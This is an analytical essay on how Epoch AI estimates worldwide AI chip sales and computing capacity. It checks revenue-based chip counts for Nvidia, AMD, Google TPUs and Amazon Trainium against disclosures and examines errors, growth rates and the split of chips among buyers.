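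Nvidia doesn't consistently break down Compute revenue by chip model, but its executives often give strong hints. For example, they said Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch estimates from such remarks that the previous generation, Hopper, brought in about 80% of Compute revenue in 2023 and 2024. "Hopper" here means the H100 and H200, which Epoch counts together because Nvidia never separated their sales.

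For fiscal year 2025, with 97% of Compute revenue from hardware and an average Hopper price of $28,200, the calculation is:

$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million chips

Epoch's price range for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, gives 2.5 to 3.2 million.

Epoch AI's own quarterly estimates, from January 2026, add up to 2.67 million for calendar year 2024. The periods differ by a month, but rounding Hopper's share to 80% probably explains most of the gap. Subtracting the $11 billion for Blackwell and about 13% for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, leaves about 76% for Hopper. With that share, the formula also gives 2.67 million.

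Dividing revenue among chip generations is harder when several are on sale at once. In April 2026, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) cut its forecast for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, from 29% to 22% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments that year. It expected Blackwell to make up over 70% and Hopper 7%. These are shares of chips, so an analyst would have to weight them by price before using them to divide revenue.

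Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters. Epoch AI assigns sales to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter, which puts some sales in the wrong calendar quarter when sales are growing fast. Data for the latest quarter can also be incomplete. In Epoch's January 2026 table, Nvidia's sales for the fourth quarter of 2025 were only 0.72 million H100e because the revenue data ended on October 26. Epoch marks such rows as incomplete, but a chart that included them without that label would show a false drop in sales.

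By April, Epoch's figure for the same quarter was 2,957,362 H100e, a measure of computing power. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) presented this as a count of units shipped. Epoch counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100e, so the number of chips was probably closer to 1.2 million.

### Where the prices come from

Nvidia doesn't usually publish prices for its main AI chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Epoch combines press reports, analysts' estimates, executives' remarks and estimates of production costs into a range for each chip:

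| Chip | Main evidence | Epoch's price range |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | Press and analysts' reports of about $10,000 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | Analysts' estimates, during a shortage | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | Reports of $20,000–25,000 late in the year, adjusted upward | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | Server prices, adjusted upward | $22,000–30,000 |
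| B200 in GB200 systems | Prices of complete racks, minus networking | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 in GB300 systems | The GB200 range plus 10–20% | $38,000–49,000 |

The best evidence for Hopper sales comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in October 2025 that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million of these chips outside China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip, but both numbers look rounded. Epoch's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, which would put the average closer to $30,000 if the chip count is right.

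Epoch considers several explanations for the extra $26 billion besides rounding. Some of the revenue could come from server parts, software, or the L40, a cheaper data center GPU whose sales Epoch sets to zero. Epoch doubts the L40 explains much, since an analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 to 3 billion for 2023. Epoch could also have assigned too little revenue to other chip generations.

Estimating the price from production costs is much less precise, because Nvidia doesn't disclose its margin on individual chips and a small change in the assumed margin changes the result a lot. Epoch estimates from a list of components that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If Nvidia's gross margin is 75% of the price, the price is $6,400 ÷ 0.25, or $25,600. If the margin is 80%, the price is $32,000, a quarter more. Huang gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 when he presented the B200 in March 2024.

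Nvidia sells some chips in complete servers, which adds to the uncertainty. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sells for 38% more than the eight chips alone. When Nvidia sells the server, some of the extra money counts as Compute revenue, so dividing that revenue by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number of chips. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. By a 2023 estimate, servers built by Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data center revenue, so parts other than GPUs would account for less than 10% of that revenue.

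Networking can cause the opposite error. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, together with ordinary processors and a lot of networking equipment. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 to 3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Nvidia records part of that money as Networking revenue, so dividing Compute revenue by the full rack price per GPU would give too few chips. Epoch therefore uses a lower price range, and it describes its widening of that range as "somewhat unprincipled".

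### Epoch's count against Nvidia's

Huang's speech in October 2025 also provides a check on the chip counts. According to CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), his presentation put Blackwell shipments at 6 million GPUs, excluding China. The slide included the note "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Nvidia had counted each of the two dies (pieces of silicon) in a Blackwell chip as a GPU, so it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by the usual count.

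Comparing the two generations without this correction exaggerates growth. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) compares an expected 20 million units of the newer generation with 4 million Hoppers, which looks like a fivefold increase. Those 20 million units are 10 million chips, or 2.5 times the number of Hoppers.

Epoch's model, run through October 2025 and also excluding chips made for China, gives these results:

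| Generation | Nvidia's count | Epoch's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million | about 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | about 15% too low |
| Both | 7 million | 6.8 million | about 2% too low |

The errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips, but less so in computing power, because Blackwell chips are more powerful. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, Nvidia's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and Epoch's to 10.7 million, about 7% less.

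The close match for Hopper is weak evidence for the method, because Epoch AI already knew Nvidia's figure and used it to set its price assumptions. In January 2026, Epoch found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total barely changed.

The Blackwell comparison is more informative. Epoch's 90% intervals for Nvidia's chips extend about 17% in either direction for most quarters and models. Adding up the top ends of all the Blackwell intervals gives 2.97 million, slightly below the disclosed 3 million. The 90% interval for the sum would be narrower unless every quarter had the same error, so the disclosed count lies outside it. The intervals are probably too narrow for Blackwell, though one miss in two comparisons doesn't prove that they are too narrow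 in general.

Epoch offers three explanations for the gap. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch assumes, including the standalone B200 and the less powerful B100. Or Epoch's price estimates for Blackwell may be too high. Rounding is unlikely to be the cause, because Epoch's estimate corresponds to only about 5.1 million dies, and Epoch expects the head of a listed company to round sales down.

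Misallocated revenue can explain less than half of the gap. Epoch's 0.3 million extra Hopper chips represent roughly $8.5 billion. At Epoch's prices, that would buy about 0.22 million Blackwell chips, but the shortfall is 0.46 million.

Lower prices could explain all of it. Epoch's model gives Blackwell about $100 billion in revenue, or about $33,000 per chip if Nvidia shipped 3 million. That is at the bottom of Epoch's price range for the GB200 and below its entire range for the GB300. But at HSBC's rack prices of $2.6 million for the GB200 and $3 million for the GB300, minus 10–18% for networking, the same revenue works out to 2.9 to 3.2 million chips.

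Nvidia's statements about deliveries also suggest that Epoch's count is low. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-chip racks a week. At that rate, they would install about 0.94 million chips in a quarter, whereas Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 0.65 million Blackwell chips to all customers in the second quarter of 2025. The rate may not have lasted, and some racks could have come from earlier sales, so this is only modest evidence for a higher count.

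If cheaper versions are the cause, the gap in computing power is a little smaller than the gap in chips, because a standalone B200 has a lower rated speed than one in a GB200 system. If the prices are too high for every version, later estimates, which are mostly Blackwell, will also be too low. Applying the same correction to the fourth quarter of 2025 would raise Nvidia's estimated sales from 2.96 million to about 3.5 million H100e.

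Nvidia's count has weaknesses too, since news reports disagree on the period it covers. TrendForce, citing CNBC, gives the past four quarters, while CRN describes the 6 million as shipments "so far this year". CRN's reading would exclude about 0.2 million chips that Epoch dates to late 2024, which would widen the gap. Investing.com's summary of the speech, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), describes 6 million as the number Nvidia expected to ship in the first five quarters of production. If that were right, the figure would include future sales, and Epoch's estimate might not be low. Epoch, like TrendForce and CRN, treats the figure as shipments already made.

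Other numbers from Huang's presentations also need care. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* that Nvidia's finance team had to clarify a revenue forecast from the same speech, and that the actual figure was lower. Earlier in 2025, Huang's slides put Blackwell sales to the four largest American cloud companies at 3.6 million GPUs (Manufacturing Dive, 2025). Epoch estimates that Nvidia had delivered only about 1.4 million Blackwell chips, or 2.7 million dies, to all customers by the end of June, so the figure on the slide was probably for orders.

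Epoch AI can also test its totals by calculating how much memory, packaging and silicon the estimated chips would need and comparing the result with estimates of supply, as its *AI chip components documentation* describes. This could reveal a large overestimate, since Nvidia can't sell chips that its suppliers couldn't make. It is less useful for finding an underestimate, because other chip makers might have used the remaining components.

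Epoch decided not to resolve the Blackwell gap. Its July 2026 methodology still reported the same comparison and prices, and as of June its changelog listed no revisions to the Nvidia or AMD models after January.

### Why AMD is harder

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its EPYC server processors, as part of its data center division, and rarely discloses how much comes from each. Epoch relies mainly on AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, out of $12.6 billion for the division. To spread the annual total over the four quarters, Epoch uses a statement by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, that revenue from the MI300 series passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter.

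AMD's main product in 2024 was the MI300X, which Epoch prices at $10,000 to $15,000, partly based on a report that Microsoft paid about $10,000. If all $5 billion came from that chip, AMD sold roughly 333,000 to 500,000 of them, depending on the price. Epoch's detailed estimate, which includes cheaper models, adds up to about 480,000 chips. AMD has not published a comparable count, so this estimate can't be tested the way the one for Nvidia was.

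The split among models is uncertain too. Epoch calculates the price of the MI300A, a chip for scientific supercomputers, by dividing the cost of the El Capitan supercomputer by the number of chips in it. Epoch states in its methodology that El Capitan used 44,500 MI300As, that AMD delivered most of them in the second and third quarters of 2024, and that sales then declined. But in Epoch's table, MI300A sales peak in the fourth quarter and total 110,000 for the year. Unless other customers bought many more MI300As than El Capitan used, the table's figure is too high. Limiting the MI300A to 44,500 and moving the leftover revenue to the MI300X would lower the 2024 total by only 6%, to about 450,000 chips.

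For 2025, Epoch had no annual figure on which to base its estimate. American export controls blocked sales of one AMD chip to China, and demand for the new MI325X was weak. Epoch estimates that Instinct's share of data center revenue fell from about half in late 2024 to 25–40% in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8–1.3 billion. For the third quarter, when AMD launched the MI350 series, the methodology gives a range of 35–50% in the text but 40–53% in a table. You, Somala and Edelman (2025) use the same revenue shares and price ranges in an earlier version, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

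Epoch estimates that the MI325X sold for $10,000 to $20,000 in the same period, a wide range because the largest customers probably got discounts. At those prices, $500 million of revenue could come from 25,000 to 50,000 chips. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch estimates sales of 27,000, with an interval from 16,000 to 44,000. The top of that interval is 2.7 times the bottom, compared with about 1.4 times for Nvidia's B200 in the same quarter.

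These errors matter for judging AMD's growth or market share, but much less for the world total. Epoch's estimate for AMD in 2024 is about 550,000 H100e. A 30% error in that figure would change the total as much as a 6% error in the number of Hopper chips.

### From revenue to working chips

Chip makers' revenue lags behind production because finished chips can sit in inventory before they are sold. Epoch AI adjusts for this lag when it estimates how many components Nvidia and AMD use, since suppliers provide the memory and silicon before the companies can record a sale. Installation adds a further delay, which was about three months at Abilene and can be longer if a site has no power, as with the Prometheus tents.

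Lockwood (2026) argues in *GTC 2026 recap* that new chips can take about a year to start earning money. Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.2, the first model trained partly on such racks, until December 2025. The first model trained entirely on them, GPT-5.3-Codex, followed in February 2026. This gap measures how long a new generation of chips takes to produce a finished model, and it overstates the typical delay before a chip is in use. One early rack isn't a large cluster, training takes months, and OpenAI could have used the chips for experiments or serving users long before it released either model.

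Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 13.6 million H100 equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025. If chips were installed one quarter after sale, only about 10.7 million would have been installed by then. The total sold a quarter or two before a given date is therefore a better guide to the capacity running on that date than the latest total.

The delay also affects comparisons between sales and construction. When AMD's sales fall in one quarter, its customers could still be installing as many chips as before from earlier deliveries. Sales and installations are easier to compare over a full year, because a delay of a few months then moves a smaller share of the chips from one period to the next.

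## Estimating Google's and Amazon's own chips, and the world total

Epoch estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from sales revenue, but it can't do this for Google's and Amazon's chips. Both companies long kept their chips in their own data centers, where customers could rent but not buy them, and neither regularly reports how many it has. For Google, Epoch uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. No Amazon supplier's accounts are as informative, so Epoch based its first estimate on the size of two data centers, and that estimate was about 80% too high.

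### From Broadcom's revenue to Google's chips

Google decides the overall design of its TPUs. Broadcom turns that design into a physical layout, orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and sells the finished chips to Google. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter, but the figure includes networking chips and custom processors for other customers. Epoch AI therefore multiplies Broadcom's AI chip revenue for fiscal year 2025 by the share from custom processors and by Google's share of those:

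$20 billion × 0.65 × 0.90 ≈ $12 billion

The 65% comes from a remark by Broadcom's executives about one quarter, which Epoch applies to the whole year. The 90% comes from analysts' estimates. Google's share was easier to estimate for 2024. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that from Broadcom's $8–8.5 billion in custom processor revenue leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Google's capital spending then grew by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion, close to the first result.

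The next step is the price of a chip. Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging, circuit board and testing, which for the TPU v7 comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Epoch's median price for the v7 is $12,000. Broadcom doesn't disclose its margin on TPUs. Epoch considers 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price of the same chip between $10,000 and $14,300. Outside estimates for the v7 vary even more. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, the news site The Information at $12,000, and another analyst at $13,000.

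### How the mix of TPUs changes the answer

Google buys several versions of the TPU at once, at very different prices, and publishes little about how many of each it buys. Epoch's estimate of the split between versions relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. They describe two production lines, one for cheaper chips that mainly run finished models and one for larger chips that mainly train models, and say that each line switches quickly from one generation to the next. According to Epoch AI's changelog, Epoch revised the split on January 29, 2026, three weeks after launching the dataset, because experts said these transitions happen faster than it had assumed.

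The split affects the number of chips and their computing power differently. The table below shows what $12 billion would buy at Epoch's median prices of $4,100 for the v6e, $12,000 for the newer v7 and $6,000 for the older v5p.

| How Google spends $12 billion | Number of TPUs | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| All on the v6e | 2.9 million | 2.7 million H100e |
| 90% v6e, 10% v7 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million H100e |
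| Half v6e, half v7 | 2.0 million | 2.5 million H100e |
| Half v6e, half v5p | 2.5 million | 1.8 million H100e |

Moving half the money from the v6e to the v7 reduces the number of chips by a third but the computing power by only 7%, because the v7 costs about three times as much and is 2.5 times as fast. Moving half the money to the v5p instead reduces the computing power by a third, because the v5p costs more than the v6e and is half as fast. An error in the v7's share therefore mostly affects chip counts, while estimates in H100e are more sensitive to when Google stopped buying older designs.

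In Epoch AI's table of January 28, 2026, the v6e makes up 87% of the 2.35 million TPUs delivered from January to early November 2025. The estimates are least certain for chips that had just entered production. The estimate for the v7 in the third quarter of 2025 is 51,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 24,000 to 78,000, so the top of the interval is 3.25 times the bottom. For the v6e in the same quarter, the ratio is only 1.6.

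The method is getting harder to apply as Broadcom gains customers. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e. If both figures cover the same quarter and Google's share of the revenue has not changed since 2025, Google would account for $9.8 billion, or about $12,200 per chip, which is close to Epoch's price for the v7.

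Those shares are unlikely to last long. Broadcom started shipping a chip for OpenAI in the same quarter, as well as a new Google chip, the TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Tan also expected shipments to two other customers to begin in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. An analyst who kept using 90% would count some of these customers' chips as TPUs.

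Google is also no longer the only buyer of TPUs. Tan revealed in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion worth, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. If Anthropic pays a different price from Google, Epoch will need an average price across both buyers to estimate the number of chips from revenue.

### How Epoch overcounted Trainium2

Amazon designs its Trainium chips through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, with help from the chip design firms Marvell and Alchip. These firms earn much less from the work than Broadcom does from TPUs, and there are few estimates of what Amazon pays. You and colleagues therefore started from two data centers that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi. They estimated that the two sites had 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, and that this was "perhaps about 50%" of all Trainium2 chips:

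1.3 million ÷ 0.5 = 2.6 million

Epoch published an estimate of 2.5 million. On February 5, Amazon announced that the number was over 1.4 million. Epoch lowered its estimate to 1.4 million on March 23, more than six weeks later.

Epoch AI probably overestimated the number of chips at the two sites and underestimated their share of Amazon's total. It now estimates that New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and Madison County about 320,000. Together they had 1.03 million, or 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million. If these newer figures are right, the original number for the two sites was about 26% too high, and dividing by 50% instead of 74% inflated the result by a further 48%. The assumed share therefore caused roughly 60% of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale.

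Some evidence for a higher share was already public. In the third quarter of 2025, as the Indiana site was starting up, Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% from the previous quarter, which suggests that most of the rented chips were at that site. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed far more of the chips than Amazon's own services did. Amazon has since said that Anthropic's Claude models run on more than one million Trainium2 chips. That would be over 70% of 1.4 million, although Amazon may have installed more chips by then.

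Epoch could also have given more weight to a February 2025 forecast from the bank Morgan Stanley that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch's current estimate of 2025 deliveries is the same. But an estimate from the research firm Omdia suggested a higher number. Omdia estimated that Amazon had deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, without saying how many were older models.

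Epoch AI's January table gives no 90% interval for Trainium2, so the disclosure can't be used to test one. The table only notes that Epoch was "relatively confident" that more than 2 million shipped in 2024 and 2025, which turned out to be wrong. Most intervals in the dataset run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate. An interval that wide for Trainium2 would have run from 1.7 to 3.8 million, which also misses the true figure.

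Epoch's current methodology models the same data center evidence more carefully and gives a central estimate of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. The interval barely includes 1.4 million, and this isn't a real test of the model because Epoch published it after Amazon's announcement. The model does show that estimates from this kind of evidence should have had very wide intervals, though Epoch did warn users on the dataset's main page that Trainium was its least certain estimate.

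The corrected estimates are still not fully consistent. Epoch's timeline has Amazon receiving 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, for a total of 750,000. Epoch also estimates that the two data centers were already running about 750,000 by mid-2025, which would leave none for Anthropic's older sites, Amazon's other customers or Amazon itself. Either deliveries came earlier than Epoch assumes or the two sites had fewer chips than it estimates. Amazon said New Carlisle had nearly 500,000 in October, which makes it more likely that the sites had fewer.

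The 1.1 million chips that didn't exist made up about 0.7 million H100e, or 5%, of the 15 million world total that Epoch announced in January. The mistake affected Amazon's rank much more. The January table puts Amazon's deliveries in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 388,000 H100e. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which appears to use the corrected data, puts them at 221,000, slightly less than AMD's 226,000.

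### Adding up the world total

Epoch AI launched the dataset with a total of "more than 15 million" H100e. The rows of its January 28 table add up to more than that:

| Designer | Total sold, million H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon, before the correction | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 18.1 | 100% |

Epoch has since raised the total to around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The launch figure also describes the stock near the end of 2025, so the difference between the two does not mean that the world gained 5 million H100e in a few months. The January table covered only about a month of the fourth quarter for Nvidia and Google, and none of it for AMD. Using Voronoi's figures to complete the quarter adds about 3.1 million H100e. Correcting the Trainium2 figure removes 0.7 million, which brings the total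 to 20.5 million.

Fewer chips were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates about 16 million H100e in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which supports the higher estimate. But CoreWeave counts from delivery rather than from Nvidia's recorded sale, so the full delay may be longer.

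The total has probably doubled since then. Epoch AI reported on November 18, 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth started from the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025, about 42 million had been sold by September 2026. The result is the same if quarterly sales started at 4.5 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 and grew at a rate of 2.5-fold a year. This estimate is an extrapolation, so it is less reliable than the figure of 20 million for 2025.

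### How fast the total is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. To estimate the growth rate, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e sold in each quarter. In February 2025, Epoch had estimated growth of 2.3-fold a year for Nvidia's chips alone.

The other designers account for only part of the difference. A line fitted to Nvidia's sales alone in the January table, excluding the incomplete first and last quarters, gives 3.3-fold growth. The choice of period probably matters more, because the newer series starts in 2022, just before sales surged.

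Including the incomplete quarters also lowers the growth rate for all designers together, because the figure for the unfinished last quarter is low. The same fit gives 3.4-fold growth with those quarters and 3.9-fold without them. Epoch doesn't state whether it left them out, but its figure of 3.3 is closer to the result that includes them.

The table has no AMD, Amazon or Huawei chips before 2024, so their existing sales appear as sudden growth in that year's first quarter, which raises the measured growth rate. Epoch considers the effect minimal because it estimates that the three companies accounted for less than 10% of production at the time. In its table, however, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold that quarter. Leaving them out lowers the growth rate for complete quarters from 3.9 to about 3.6.

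A single rate summarizes the whole period poorly because growth slowed after 2023. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 took off, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The January table already showed this slowdown, with sales growing 5.9-fold from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2023. From the first quarter of 2024, when the table first includes all five designers, to the third quarter of 2025, they grew 2.6-fold a year.

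An annual growth factor of 2.5 is a better starting point for a forecast than 3.3, because there is no sign of another surge like that of 2023. Using 3.3 would make projected sales 74% higher after two years. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch found that the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

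### What the total leaves out

Epoch AI believes that the AI chips it doesn't track make up less than 10% of the world's computing power, but says its research on most of the companies involved was limited. If the share were 10%, the total for 2025 would be missing about 2.2 million H100e, more than twice the computing power of all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

The known cases suggest a smaller gap. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. Meeting that target would have added only about 1% to the world total. Intel wrote off $361 million in Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. There is little public information about Microsoft's Maia chips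 or those of the startups Cerebras and SambaNova.

Epoch also left out Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because it had too little evidence to estimate the chip's volume. Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 that year. For Amazon's older chips, Epoch's estimate for 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million. These older chips are only about 30% as fast as Trainium2, so even a million of them would make up less than a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips.

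The count also excludes consumer GPUs. Some people use gaming cards for small-scale AI work, but these cards are less suitable for large models, and close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers. The total therefore measures the capacity of dedicated AI chips, and a researcher studying what individuals can run at home would need a different source.

Epoch never subtracts retired chips, which inflates its total, but not by much so far. The chips in the January table that were sold in 2022 and 2023 come to 1.6 million H100e, so even if their owners had scrapped all of them, the total for the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%. Epoch's data omits chips from before 2022, some of which may still be running.

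Epoch's total omits custom chips from other companies, and this gap is likely to grow. OpenAI has a new chip, and Tan says in MarketBeat's transcript that he expects Meta to deploy 3 GW of MTIA chips by the end of 2028. At Colossus 1's computing power per watt, that would be roughly 2 million H100e, and newer chips should do considerably better. Unless Epoch adds these chips, its total will understate both the world's capacity and its growth.

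## Dividing the chips among owners and users

Epoch divides the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 among their owners. It can credit Google and Amazon with all the chips they designed. Nvidia's chips, about two-thirds of the total, are harder to assign because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer bought.

### What Nvidia discloses about its customers

Nvidia often tells investors how much of its data center revenue came from its largest customers as a group. Epoch AI lists five of these statements:

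| Quarter ending | Group that Nvidia described | Share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% |

The last figure covers a larger group than the others. Epoch assumes that the cloud providers are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that the hyperscalers are those four plus Meta, which has no cloud business. Nvidia's finance chief referred to the "top five" companies, which supports the second assumption. If Meta accounted for 13% in mid-2025, the five companies' combined share fell from about 63% to a little over 50% in half a year.

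Even these statements are partly estimates. Server makers buy much of Nvidia's hardware, so Nvidia works out who the final buyers are from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. Its regulatory filings give percentages for some unnamed customers, many of which are server makers.

For individual buyers, Epoch uses estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each bought in 2024, including 485,000 for Microsoft out of 1.2 million for the five hyperscalers. Epoch uses only the proportions from Omdia, and scales them so that the five companies add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue:

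485,000 ÷ 1,199,000 × 45% ≈ 18%

Epoch chose 45% to match Bloomberg's figures, with an allowance for Oracle, so Omdia provides no separate evidence for the buyers' combined share. Omdia and Bloomberg do agree on the buyers' relative sizes.

Epoch then averages the estimates and converts them to shares of data center revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue becomes 19 ÷ 0.88 = 21.6%, which Epoch enters as 21%.

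| Buyer | Bloomberg, January 2025 | Omdia, 2024, scaled | Epoch, 2024 | Epoch, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | No estimate | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, and the last two are shares of its data center revenue.

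### Adjusting the shares until they fit

Epoch found no comparable analysts' estimates for 2025, when it thinks Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. It therefore adjusted the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's statements and the hyperscalers' capital spending.

Capital spending is most useful for estimating the chip purchases of Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Meta $72 billion and Oracle about $35 billion. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, its Nvidia purchases would have made up a smaller part of its capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely because AI was driving the increase in spending, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13%.

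A second Epoch AI calculation, which estimates Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, gives less support for this change. It yields 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch considers these results consistent with its other estimates, but on their own they would give no reason to raise Meta's share and some reason to lower Microsoft's.

Oracle's capital spending alone would suggest a share of about 6%. Epoch uses 7–8% because Oracle leases its data centers and says that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment. This share implies roughly 500,000 H100e for the first three quarters of 2025, which Epoch checks against about 250,000 at Abilene by September. However, Epoch now dates Abilene's second building to December, which would halve the September figure. The comparison still doesn't contradict the estimate, but it is a weaker check, because three-quarters of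 the chips would have to be elsewhere or not yet installed.

Amazon and Google are the hardest to estimate because they also spend heavily on their own chips. Epoch raised its estimates of their shares mainly because the 2024 figures for the four cloud companies add up to less than the 50% that Nvidia reported. Amazon and Google also appear to have kept buying Nvidia chips. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, or about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the year. Customers canceled or delayed some of those orders, but they probably also bought other Nvidia chips.

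Epoch's description of these adjustments doesn't quite match the result. It moves Amazon up one point and Google down one, then adds about two points to each, which would give 11% for Amazon and 9% for Google, but it reports about 9% for both. The two-point difference for Amazon equals roughly 0.2 million H100e of Nvidia's 2025 sales. The final shares for the four cloud companies also add up to only 46–47%. This may be partly because Epoch scaled down all five hyperscalers' shares to a total of 53% for the quarter ending in January 2026.

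Nvidia disclosed the group percentages and the companies disclosed their capital spending, while the individual shares for 2024 come from analysts. Every individual share for 2025 is Epoch's judgment. Microsoft's share is the best supported, because two analysts agreed on it and the company's capital spending is roughly consistent with it. The split between Amazon and Google has the weakest support.

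### From revenue shares to a ranking

A hyperscaler with 10% of Nvidia's revenue gets slightly more than 10% of the chips, because large customers pay less for each one. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they get for their money is higher than the average price implies by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers account for half the market and get a 7.5% discount, the correction factor is 0.9625 ÷ 0.925, or 1.04. SemiAnalysis reported discounts of 5–10%, which would put the factor between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch applies the correction to hyperscalers and excludes chips made for China from their purchases.

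It then adds the other designers' chips. For AMD, it relies on Omdia's estimates that Meta bought about half of the MI300X chips sold in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch doubts that two buyers bought such a large share and treats these as high-end figures. For Meta's share in 2025, it uses a range of 30% to 60%.

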